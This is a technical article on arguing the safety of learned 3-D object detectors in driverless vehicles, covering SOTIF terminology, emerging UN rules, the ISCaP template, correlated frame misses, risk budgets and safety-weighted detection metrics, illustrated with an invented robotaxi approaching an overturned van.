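# Building a Safety Case for Learned 3-D Object Detection under Occlusion, Unusual Poses and Unfamiliar Shapes

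## What a safety case must show about a learned 3-D detector

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written them for decades, and developers of automated vehicles now do too. One of the harder parts to write covers perception, the software that locates other road users from sensor data. Much of perception is done by a learned 3-D detector, a model trained on recorded drives that turns LiDAR or camera data into boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians. These detectors do well in ordinary traffic but worse when objects are partly hidden behind something else (occlusion), are in unusual poses, or have shapes that were scarce in the training data. Nobody knows how to eliminate these failures completely through training, so the safety case has to argue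 that the vehicle is acceptably safe despite them.

The running example is an invented robotaxi that carries passengers on city streets, without a driver, at up to 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). A van is lying on its side in the robotaxi's lane, some way ahead.

### From sensor data to a box

A LiDAR sensor sends out short laser pulses and times their echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres per nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres out and back, and the surface is 30 metres away. This distance and the direction of the beam together give one point in space. A full sweep produces a point cloud, often of a hundred thousand points or more, most of them on the road and on buildings. Only surfaces that face the sensor return points, so a car ahead appears as a patch of points on its rear and perhaps one side, and the detector has to infer the rest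 of the body.

A camera records colour and fine detail but not distance, so a camera-based detector has to estimate depth from perspective, the apparent size of familiar objects, or a comparison of overlapping views.

A common detector design divides the space around the vehicle into a grid of small cells and computes a list of numbers for each cell from the sensor data that falls into it. Further layers of the network mix each cell's numbers with those of its neighbours. These numbers are the learned features, and no engineer chooses what they mean. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions of them, until the output boxes match boxes that human annotators drew around objects in recorded drives. The last layer gives each cell a confidence score for containing an object's centre and proposes a box. The software then removes near-duplicate boxes and those that score below a chosen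 cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes the vehicle miss fewer objects but brake more often for things that do not exist.

Seven numbers make up the usual box,

$$b = (x, y, z, l, w, h, \theta),$$

that is, the position of the centre, the length, width and height, and the heading, an angle about the vertical axis. A class label ("car", "pedestrian") and the confidence score accompany them.

This format holds only one angle, although a rigid object can turn about three axes. A van on its side still fits an upright box if its width and height are swapped, but a car resting on a barrier with its nose raised 30 degrees does not fit tightly. If the car is 4.5 m long and 1.5 m high, the smallest upright box around it measures about 4.65 m by 3.55 m in side view, nearly two and a half times the area of the car's outline. Even a perfect detector could not describe this car tightly, because the format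 cannot record the tilt.

### What counts as a miss, and what the benchmark score hides

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with the annotators' boxes. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union, the volume that the two boxes share divided by the volume that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(A \cap B)}{\mathrm{vol}(A \cup B)}.$$

Suppose a car's true box is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, and the detector outputs a box of the right size and heading but half a metre too far forward. The overlap, measured as intersection over union, is 4.0/5.0, or 0.8. If the half-metre error is sideways instead, the overlap is 1.3/2.3, or about 0.57. KITTI, a widely used public benchmark, requires an overlap of 0.7 for cars, so the lengthwise error passes and the sideways error counts as a miss. A 180-degree heading error doesn't change the overlap, since the reversed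 box fills the same space. This matters for a vehicle being towed backwards, because a planner may predict its path in the wrong direction.

A missed object, or false negative, is a real object for which the detector outputs no usable box. Benchmarks count a box as usable if its overlap with the labelled box meets a set threshold. For the robotaxi, the better test is whether the box would have led the vehicle to brake or steer in time, and a loose box directly ahead may pass that test.

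Two ratios summarise the counts. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, and precision is the share of its boxes that correspond to a real object. Both depend on the confidence cut-off. Average precision (AP), the standard benchmark score, removes this dependence by averaging precision over all levels of recall for one class. For a small case, take five real cars and five output boxes, which in order of falling confidence are right, right, wrong, right and right. One car has no box. At the four correct boxes precision stands at 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, and the missing car contributes zero, so

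$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.8 + 0}{5} = 0.71.$$

(Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve, which shifts the figure a little.)

Average precision (AP) is reasonable for ranking detectors, but it is poor evidence that a detector is safe. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 cars, ten of them overturned. A detector that finds every upright car, misses every overturned one and produces no false boxes would still have an AP of 0.99. AP also gives a parked car in a side street the same weight as an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, and it averages over every possible confidence cut-off, although the robotaxi uses only one. A safety case can cite AP, but it also needs claims about particular objects in particular places, and evidence gathered to support those claims.

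### How the argument looks on paper

Safety engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language from the University of York. A goal is a claim that the case must support. A strategy is the reasoning by which a goal splits into smaller goals. At the bottom sit items of evidence, such as test reports, which GSN calls solutions. Context and assumptions hang at the side of whatever depends on them. For the invented robotaxi, one strand in three lines might run:

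- Goal: on city streets at up to 50 km/h, the robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk through missed vehicles in its path.
- Strategy: argue over each known condition under which the detector misses vehicles, and then over the conditions that nobody has found yet.
- Evidence: track tests with overturned vehicles, logs of supervised driving, and an estimate of how often new conditions still turn up.

A safety case should state each assumption beside the evidence that depends on it, for instance that the vans on the test track reflect laser light as crashed vans on a street do. If that assumption is false, the track tests do not support the goal, even if the vehicle passed them all. The notation is useful mostly because it helps reviewers find such dependencies, though a neat diagram can still contain a bad argument. Guides to what an argument for this kind of system should contain include ISO/PAS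 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, UL 4600 on autonomous products, and AMLAS, a method for components that use machine learning.

### A failure without a fault

ISO 26262 is a long-standing safety standard for electronics in cars. It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it look for random hardware failures and systematic errors in hardware or software, and add measures to prevent or control both.

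Suppose the robotaxi fails to detect the van on its side, and engineers examine the robotaxi for faults. The LiDAR fired every pulse and recorded every echo. The processor made no arithmetic errors. The weights in memory exactly match those that training produced, and the code does what its programmers intended. The network computed a low score for an arrangement of points unlike nearly everything in its training data, so the software dropped the box, as designed. The engineers would find little to repair under ISO 26262, which treats the intended functionality as safe and hazards as the result of deviations from it.

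A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called SOTIF, covers hazardous behavior in vehicles free of such faults. The first cause it lists as an example is a function's inability to perceive the environment correctly, and its introduction specifically mentions machine learning as a technique to which these causes are relevant. The two standards are complementary, and a robotaxi needs both. Separate standards cover attacks on the vehicle's software (ISO/SAE 21434) and eye injuries from the LiDAR beam (a laser safety standard).

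ISO (2022) acknowledges that performance limitations can be read as systematic faults, but separates the two because their countermeasures differ. This reasoning seems right for learned detectors. Calling a detector's failure to recognise overturned vans a fault presupposes a specification from which the detector departed, and no one has written a complete specification of what a vehicle looks like from every side in every state of damage. The repair also differs. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and leave the rest alone, but retraining on overturned vans changes weights that are also used to detect upright ones, so the developer has to test both again.

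### From triggering condition to harm

Safety cases for perception use terms from ISO 21448 throughout. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in the given context by their society's moral standards, so engineering data alone cannot set the threshold. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the driving system is specified to work. For the robotaxi, these are certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather.

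A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification, such as the box format's lack of a number for tilt, or a limit of technical performance, such as a detector's drop in recall on overturned vehicles. By definition, the gap or limit also contributes to hazardous behaviour when something activates it, or leaves the system unable to deal with foreseeable misuse. A triggering condition is the specific condition of a driving scenario that activates the insufficiency. ISO calls it a potential triggering condition until engineers have established that it has this effect, and applies the same qualifier to insufficiencies. For example, a van on its side is a potential triggering condition until a test shows that the robotaxi fails to brake for it.

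With these terms ISO describes a chain of causes and effects. For the invented robotaxi it runs as follows.

1. A van lies on its side in the lane. This is the triggering condition.
2. It activates a performance limit in the detector, whose training data contained almost no vehicles in that pose.
3. The detector outputs no box for the van. ISO's name for such a wrong result from one component is an output insufficiency.
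4. The planner has no obstacle to plan around and holds 50 km/h. This is hazardous behaviour at the level of the vehicle, and the source of the hazard.
5. The van's driver is still inside. The hazard now coincides with a situation in which it can injure someone, and the result is a hazardous event.
6. Nobody brings the event under control, and the collision causes harm.

ISO distinguishes the source of the harm, which is the vehicle's behaviour, from the factors that contribute to it, which here are the occupied van and the lack of control. In a car with a human driver, the driver often prevents the sixth step by braking. The robotaxi has no driver to do this. ISO gives a passenger unbuckling during the ride as an example of indirect misuse, meaning conduct that does not cause the hazardous behaviour but can make an accident more severe.

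A developer may break the chain at any link, and the safety case should state which one. If the robotaxi relies on the LiDAR detector alone, the detector's weakness leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and ISO calls the weakness a single-point functional insufficiency. If a separate radar function would also stop the vehicle, harm occurs only if that function fails too, and the insufficiency is multiple-point. The radar function reduces risk only to the extent that it does not fail together with the detector. One triggering condition may activate both weaknesses, so a safety case that multiplies their failure probabilities has to show why the failures are independent.

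The chain also applies to false detections. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. Lowering the confidence cut-off to detect more overturned vans increases the risk of such errors, so the safety case must address false detections as well as missed objects.

ISO defines two more terms for deciding when the risk is low enough. An acceptance criterion expresses the absence of unreasonable risk, for example no more than one accident in a given distance, based on traffic statistics. A validation target is a value used to argue that the criterion is met, for example no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given duration. The standard's examples give the distance and duration only as X and Y, so the developer has to choose the numbers and justify them.

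### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO uses "scenario" to mean a sequence of scenes over time, including what the actors do. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows of them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the robotaxi stops behind an upright van, as in many tests | Area 2: the robotaxi has failed on the track to brake for a van on its side |
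| Unknown | Area 4: a street scene no one has thought of, which the robotaxi would handle well | Area 3: a combination no one has thought of, in which the robotaxi would miss something it must not miss |

SOTIF work aims to shrink the known and unknown hazardous areas until the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures, is acceptable. For a known hazardous scenario, the developer can change the system or restrict where it drives, then test again. If the change worked, the scenario moves to the known and harmless group. Nobody can write a test for a scenario that nobody has thought of, but the developer can search for unknown hazardous scenarios to make them known, and can estimate the total probability of those still undiscovered. ISO therefore covers the evaluation of known and unknown scenarios in separate clauses, each with its own assessment of residual risk.

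The table's categories are less clear-cut in practice, because they depend on how finely scenarios are divided. If "overturned van" is one scenario, a successful test in dry daylight is enough to cover it. If the same van behind a rubbish skip at dusk counts as another scenario, the tests cover only a tiny part of the scenario space, and that part shrinks with every further attribute considered relevant. Scenarios can also change category. A retrained detector may miss an object that its predecessor found, so that a scenario testers had classed as harmless becomes hazardous without their knowledge. A claim that the known scenarios are under control therefore means little unless it specifies the scenario catalogue and the software version.

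The 2022 edition of ISO 21448, the first full edition, replaced a preliminary specification from 2019. It extended the scope to every level of driving automation and added a clause on the period after release. A revision is at an early stage: the project page for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026) records the start of a working-draft study on 3 July 2026, with a scope statement that matches the published one. Committee drafts and ballots normally follow that stage, so developers writing safety cases today work to the 2022 edition.

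### Who now asks for the argument

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but the safety case is becoming a legal duty in many countries. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the first international rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but its members include the large car markets of Asia and North America. It works under two treaties, so there were two votes. According to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), the committee for the 1958 Agreement adopted a new UN Regulation, and the committee for the 1998 Agreement established a Global Technical Regulation (GTR). They are numbered 185 and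 26, respectively.

A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Each country can choose whether to write a GTR into its own law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The European Union, Japan and South Korea work under the treaty for UN Regulations. The United States, Canada and China took part in the vote under the treaty for GTRs, which 13 countries supported, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

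Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) misleadingly put its entry into force about a month away. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the treaty's parties in a notice dated 30 July 2026, which started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object in that period, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, about 30 January 2027. CTV News reports that there are 62 parties, so 13 objections would stop it. That seems unlikely, since more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those agreed. An individual party can still give notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

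GTR No. 26 has no comparable date, because each country decides for itself. According to the session reports in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), China's representative described a national regulation that builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. In the United States, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating guidance that remains voluntary. GlobalAutoRegs, an online register of the forum's working papers, lists the safety case among the possible chapters and gives 31 July 2027 as the scheduled end of the comment period.

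Both instruments cover systems that perform the whole driving task within a defined ODD. The manufacturer must operate an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and document a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence. It must also continue reporting once the vehicles are in service. The system must at least match a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or a designated assessor, depending on the country, reviews the case. Inside Global Tech adds that regulators will audit how well the manufacturer's scenario analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. An overturned vehicle on a city street would probably count as one.

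The rules largely leave manufacturers to work out how good the detector must be. In a session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring more than on strict pass/fail tests. This suits the technology, because developers would soon train systems to pass a fixed test. It also makes the assessment depend more on the quality of the argument and the skill of the reviewer. Official guidance on how to read the requirements is not due for adoption until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

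The list of things a vehicle must respond to was still under discussion late in the drafting. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The experts noted that an annex already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians, and some asked whether the wording would then oblige vehicles to respond to insects. They deferred the matter. The definition matters in practice for a detector with a fixed set of classes, because a class missing from the specification is also likely to be missing from the training labels and the tests.

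End-to-end driving systems have no separate detector, because a single model covers everything from perception to decision. In a paper of 2 October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, Japan asked the drafting group to consider these systems. Japan is concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or trace its cause after an accident. Such a system may produce no boxes to inspect, in which case an argument about missed objects would have to start from the vehicle's behaviour.

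## Turning a vehicle-level risk target into a requirement on missed objects

Vehicle safety targets count crashes or injuries per hour or kilometre of driving, while detector tests count objects found in recorded frames. Converting one into the other is hard. Engineers interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said they struggle to specify a whole perception system and fall back on a few high-level metrics, such as safety or comfort. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein note in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) that the voting draft of UL 4600 calls for false negative and false positive rates but leaves the choice of tests to the manufacturer. They found no common method in the research literature either.

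A developer can still derive a requirement. The derivation starts with the brakes, because they determine how soon the vehicle needs a box.

### How soon the robotaxi needs a box

The invented robotaxi drives at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. Assume that half a second passes between the laser pulse and the start of braking. This includes the time taken by the tracker, the software that links boxes from successive frames into one object. The robotaxi then slows at 6 m/s², so its stopping distance is

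$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 6.9 + 16.1 = 23.0\ \text{m}.$$

Suppose a parked lorry hides an overturned van until a robotaxi travelling at about 50 km/h is 40 m away. The robotaxi needs 23 m to stop, so it has 17 m, or 1.2 seconds, in which to detect the van. At ten LiDAR sweeps a second, the detector gets 12 frames. If none of them yields a usable box, braking can no longer prevent the collision. At 30 km/h, the stopping distance would be 10 m and the detector would get 36 frames, so the requirement depends heavily on the speed that the ODD allows.

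Even a late box reduces the impact speed. The robotaxi hits the van at 6 m/s if the first box arrives at 20 m, about two frames late, and at nearly 10 m/s if it arrives at 15 m, about six frames late.

The developer also has to say which objects and which misses count. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) treats an object as relevant if minimum rules of safe behaviour would require the vehicle to act on it, with an allowance for uncertainty. The van in the lane is relevant by this definition, and a car parked in a side street usually isn't. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) says testers may reasonably ignore one missed frame in an otherwise complete track. It also warns against comparing boxes with the ground truth from the moment of measurement, because this ignores the computing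 time that passes before the robotaxi's planner can use a box.

### ISCaP: from a crash rate to single frames

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), for the part of the safety argument that connects the vehicle to the detector. An earlier template gave two sample claims, one about crashes per million miles and one about a detector that identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but did not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

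ISCaP divides driving into states, which are snapshots at the sensor's frame rate. Its top claim sets an upper limit, γ, on the probability that a randomly chosen state is a crash caused by the detector's errors. The claim assumes that the rest of the vehicle works as designed.

The developer then divides γ among hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that can lead to a crash in it. For example, a vehicle is waiting to turn left, and the detector misses or misplaces an oncoming car for enough frames that the vehicle pulls out in front of it. If the developer defines the patterns so that they don't overlap, their limits simply add up:

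$$\gamma \ge \gamma_{\text{res}} + \sum_i \gamma_i.$$

This makes γ a budget, so a developer can allow more risk in one pattern by allowing less in another. The term γ_res covers crashes that fit no listed pattern. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating it from a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios, which accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes and so leaves 0.6%. That figure is at best a starting point, because human drivers caused the reported crashes and an automated vehicle may crash in situations that people handle without trouble.

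Each pattern's limit is the product of three factors:

$$\gamma_i = P(\text{crash} \mid \text{errors, situation}) \times P(\text{errors} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{situation}).$$

A separate claim is that the list of error sequences is complete, meaning that every crash caused by misperception in this situation involves at least one of them. Engineers can support this claim with fault trees, or by simulating many drives and checking that every crash contains a listed sequence.

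Changing the detector mainly affects the middle factor. To estimate it, the developer splits the situation by conditions that affect perception but not the driving, such as lighting, or the shape and colour of the car ahead. Within each condition, a formula called a linking expression converts the single-frame miss rate into the probability of a whole hazardous sequence. The developer measures the single-frame miss rate on test data, adds a margin for sampling error, and uses the result to calculate every higher limit.

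This structure suits learned components because, after retraining, the developer can measure the frame rates again and leave the rest of the argument unchanged. This is valid only if the linking expression still describes how the new detector fails, which Salay and colleagues do not discuss.

### The stopped-car case study

The paper applies ISCaP to one pattern, a stopped car ahead. The vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h and uses PointPillars, a well-known LiDAR detector, with test data from KITTI. A physical model and simulations gave 0.48 seconds as the shortest dangerous interruption of braking. At ten frames a second, that is five frames. The tracker drops a car only after nine consecutive misses, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames. The longest approach lasts 55 frames. If misses are independent and each frame has miss probability *p*, the probability of 14 or more is

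$$\sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l}\, p^l (1-p)^{55-l}.$$

Salay and colleagues evaluated this sum for ordinary scenes and for crowded ones, which have more than ten objects within 40 m.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
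| Upper limit on share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

The total, weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, is about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Crowded scenes contribute almost nine-tenths of it, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because 67 frames with three misses leave a wide margin of error. The paper's margin should be even wider, since its normal approximation is unreliable with so few misses. An exact binomial calculation puts the upper limit near 15% and the probability of 14 misses near 4%, about 18 times the published figure.

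The paper then assumes a stopped car at every intersection, an intersection every 500 m, and a crash after every sequence of 14 misses. The resulting limit on the probability of a crash is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per state. An hour of driving contains 36,000 states, so this limit is equivalent to about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in 126 hours. The calculation demonstrates the method on a single pattern, with some deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and is not evidence that the detector is safe.

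*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the template to a camera-based 2-D detector with a monitor and uses the same count of nine plus five misses. The count depends on speed, brakes and tracker, so a developer who reuses the template needs to recalculate it.

### When frames fail together

The largest weakness of the case study is the assumption of independence. Suppose the robotaxi's detector misses vehicles in rare configurations in 10% of frames. If frames were independent, the probability of missing the van in all 12 would be

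$$0.1^{12} = 10^{-12}.$$

However, the 12 frames show the same van from nearly the same angle, a tenth of a second apart. If the average miss rate is 10% because the detector misses one such van in ten in every frame, the probability of 12 misses in a row is 10%. This is a hundred billion times the probability if misses were independent, although the measured per-frame miss rate is the same.

Salay and colleagues acknowledge that treating misses in successive frames as independent suits typical cars, but that with an unusual car one miss probably means that all later frames fail too. ISCaP can accommodate this because each condition may have its own linking expression. They suggest that rain might disturb each frame separately, whereas a car's reflective surface stays the same throughout the approach. The case study, however, uses the independent formula for every condition.

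Research on tracking supports the concern. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) gives each tracked object a hidden "detectability" that carries over from one moment to the next. Lasting features, such as distance or black paint that absorbs laser light, largely determine it. Independent misses are the special case in which an object's detectability does not depend on its previous value.

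More recently, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on public recordings and found very long failures. BEVFusion, which combines LiDAR and camera data, had no matching box for a vehicle in the recording car's lane for about 16 seconds, or about 160 frames at ten labelled frames a second. Its recall for cars on that dataset was 0.56, so if its misses were independent, the probability of 160 in a row would be about 10⁻⁵⁷. Some of the apparent misses may be badly placed boxes, because the test rejects any box more than 2 m from the object's centre, but a box that stays in the wrong place for 16 seconds is also a persistent failure.

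In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) avoid the assumption. They extend ISCaP, which both had worked on, by reasoning backwards from the crash, through the planner and tracker, to the detector. In their example, a vehicle approaches a stationary car at 15 m/s and plans to brake gently for 15 seconds, or 150 frames. They calculate that the vehicle cannot collide with the car if the detector misses it in fewer than 19 of those frames. This limit holds however the misses are distributed, because one long interruption of braking is always at least as dangerous as several short ones of the same total length.

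Engineers can model the planner and the tracker exactly because both are ordinary software. Nobody can do that for a neural network, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose to estimate the probability of the whole pattern of misses by testing, separately for different vehicle types, poses and kinds of weather. A team that records complete approaches and counts how many contain 19 misses does not have to assume that misses are independent. But it needs more data, because a 150-frame approach yields only one observation.

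Their analysis also shows that the tracker can bridge a gap in a car's detections only if it is already following the car. It cannot compensate for misses that start with the first frame. The case study's allowance of nine frames therefore does not apply to an overturned van that the detector has never found.

The method also grades collisions by severity, using the classes of ISO 26262. The speed ranges that Czarnecki and Kuwajima adopt put the robotaxi's impact at 6 m/s in S1 (light to moderate injuries) and the one at nearly 10 m/s in S2 (severe injuries). A developer could therefore allow short delays more often than long ones. But the ranges are based on injuries to belted front-seat occupants of the striking car, so they are of little use for estimating the harm to a driver trapped in an overturned van.

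### A budget for rare configurations

The robotaxi's developer now needs a number. Suppose, again as an invention, that the vehicle-level budget allows 10⁻⁷ hazardous misses per hour for objects in rare configurations. A hazardous miss means that such an object is in the robotaxi's path and the detector provides no usable box in time. Suppose also that the robotaxi meets one of these objects every 10,000 hours. Then

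$$P(\text{hazardous miss} \mid \text{encounter}) \le \frac{10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}}{10^{-4}\ \text{per hour}} = 10^{-3}.$$

The detector is allowed to fail in one encounter in a thousand. The calculation conservatively assumes that every hazardous miss causes a crash, so ISCaP's crash factor is one. A fleet that drives five million hours a year would have about 500 encounters a year and one hazardous miss every two years. If the detector persistently missed a tenth of these objects, the fleet would have 50 hazardous misses a year.

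If misses are independent between frames, a limit of 10⁻³ per encounter puts almost no constraint on single frames. A detector could miss the van in 56% of frames and still meet the requirement, because the chance of missing it in all 12 frames would be 0.56¹², or about 10⁻³. If misses tend to persist, the overall miss rate matters less than the chance that one miss follows another. The table varies that chance while keeping the miss rate at 10%.

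| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Probability of 12 misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent frames) | 10⁻¹² |
| 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 66% | 10⁻³ |
| 90% | 3 × 10⁻² |
| 100% | 10⁻¹ |

The budget is exhausted at 66%. A developer who measures only the 10% cannot tell which row applies.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) uses the same kind of budget for an emergency braking system. It multiplies the failure probability in each mode by the exposure to that mode and keeps the sum below the total budget. A rare mode is therefore allowed a high failure probability. The paper takes its total budget, 10⁻⁹ per hour, from aerospace. If the robotaxi's rare configurations had to meet that figure, the allowance per encounter would drop from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵.

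Rare configurations get a looser requirement purely because they are rare. If the robotaxi meets ten ordinary stopped cars an hour and these also receive an allowance of 10⁻⁷ per hour, it may miss only one in a hundred million. The safety case therefore depends on the estimate of how rare a configuration is as much as on any measurement of the detector. If an encounter happens every 1,000 hours instead of every 10,000, the allowed miss rate falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. Crash records and fleet logs can supply the estimate, but a fleet that doesn't recognise overturned vans will also undercount them in its logs, unless people or other sensors check the recordings.

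*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) takes a similar approach in aviation, using a fault tree to relate a system-level failure to the false positives and false negatives of a learned sign detector. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) instead treats a simulator of the complete system as a black box and searches for combinations of perception characteristics, such as detection probability and field of view, that keep the failure probability below a threshold. Its example is collision avoidance between aircraft. For the robotaxi, simulation would help where the braking formula is too simple, for instance if cyclists swerve around the van. It would still produce the wrong requirement if the simulated detector missed frames independently and the real one did not.

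### Why average precision cannot serve as the requirement

AP can't be used in this calculation because it scores each frame separately, and the budget requires a probability per encounter. Suppose detectors A and B both miss a tenth of all labelled vans. A misses every van in a random tenth of its frames, while B misses the same tenth of vans in every frame. If their confidence scores and false boxes are otherwise alike, they have the same AP. But if an approach lasts 12 frames, A misses the van in all of them once in 10¹² approaches, and B does so once in ten.

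*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely several scores correlate with the collision rate of a simulated vehicle. The correlation was 0.70 for AP averaged over classes, 0.81 for the nuScenes detection score (which combines AP with errors in position, size, heading and speed), and 0.93 for a combined score the paper introduces. AP therefore carries some information about safety, but even a perfect correlation would only let us rank detectors or fit a line through past results.

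The same paper illustrates the danger of using such a line as a forecast. Liao and colleagues assume a correlation of −0.8 and a linear relation between detection score and collisions. They estimate that also giving vehicles data from roadside sensors would reduce collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. With a lower starting figure of 1.44, the same improvement in score would eliminate collisions. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. The line reaches zero because it leaves out the situations in which the remaining collisions happen, which ISCaP's patterns represent.

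### Metrics that take safety into account

Several newer metrics focus on the part of the object that the vehicle could hit. *CornerPoint3D* (2025) notes that two boxes can have the same overlap with a car, and so the same AP, while differing greatly at the surfaces nearest the sensor. For example, a box half a metre too far away has the same overlap as one half a metre too near. If the planner aimed to stop exactly at the van's surface, the box that is too far away would lead to a collision at 2.4 m/s. A planner that leaves a few metres of space would avoid this collision.

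The score that Liao and colleagues designed checks whether a box covers the object as seen from the vehicle, and whether its nearest point and visible corners are no farther away than the real ones. They also propose a version of intersection over union that gives each part of the object a weight,

$$w = \left(\frac{\text{distance to the object's centre}}{\text{distance to the part}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

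For a 4.5 m car centred 10 m ahead and α = 2, the near end has a weight of 1.66 and the far end 0.67. This weighting can considerably change how two detectors compare. On recordings from one German intersection, a LiDAR detector with access to roadside sensors scored 67.5 without the weighting, and a detector using only the vehicle's LiDAR scored 57.0. With the weighted overlap, the scores were 55.8 and 55.1. The roadside data had helped to find objects but also pushed boxes slightly too far from the vehicle.

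Training with the weighted measure also affected planning. Liao and colleagues added it to SparseDrive, a model that learns perception and planning together, and averaged the results of ten training runs. The collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but the nuScenes detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a team that selected models by the detection score would have rejected the safer one. The evaluation compares planned paths with recorded traffic, so other road users cannot react, and it does not separately measure performance in rare configurations.

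Planner-based metrics go further by measuring whether an error changes what the vehicle does. The best-known one, by Philion and colleagues, compares the paths a planner favours given the detected objects with those it favours given the true objects. Missing the van in the lane therefore affects the score much more than missing a car in a side street. This comes close to what a safety case needs, but the scores apply to only one planner and must be recomputed for a new one. Kaul and colleagues add that the metric gives no physical quantity for an individual error.

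Their own metric for missed objects does. It is the hardest braking that would have been necessary at any moment during the miss. For a stationary object at distance *R*, it reduces to

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(R - vt)}.$$

With the robotaxi's values, the braking demand is 2.9 m/s² when the van appears at 40 m. After about six missed frames it passes 4 m/s², which Kaul and colleagues class as critical, and at 23 m it reaches the full 6 m/s². A developer can use this to see how quickly a persistent miss uses up the available braking.

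Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of errors stayed below their criticality thresholds across two datasets and three perception systems. On nuScenes, BEVFusion caused by far the least braking for phantom cars, but its missed cars accounted for the highest total braking demand. Liao and colleagues, using a different method, also found BEVFusion weaker on their safety measure than on the standard measures, where it looks strong. However, Kaul's comparison uses only one confidence cut-off, which may suit some detectors better than others.

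The braking metric's filter for possible collisions does not account for lanes, so it includes vehicles on the far side of the road. About 90% of the missed cars that the metric rated critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend the metric for finding failures to examine more closely, but say it is unsuitable for certification.

A simpler option is to weight ordinary recall by criticality, that is, by how much the vehicle needs to know about each object:

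$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,[\text{object } i \text{ detected}]}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose 40 of 1,000 vehicles are in the robotaxi's path, and each of those has a weight of one while the rest have a weight of zero. If the detector misses ten vehicles, including four in the path, plain recall is 99% and weighted recall is 90%.

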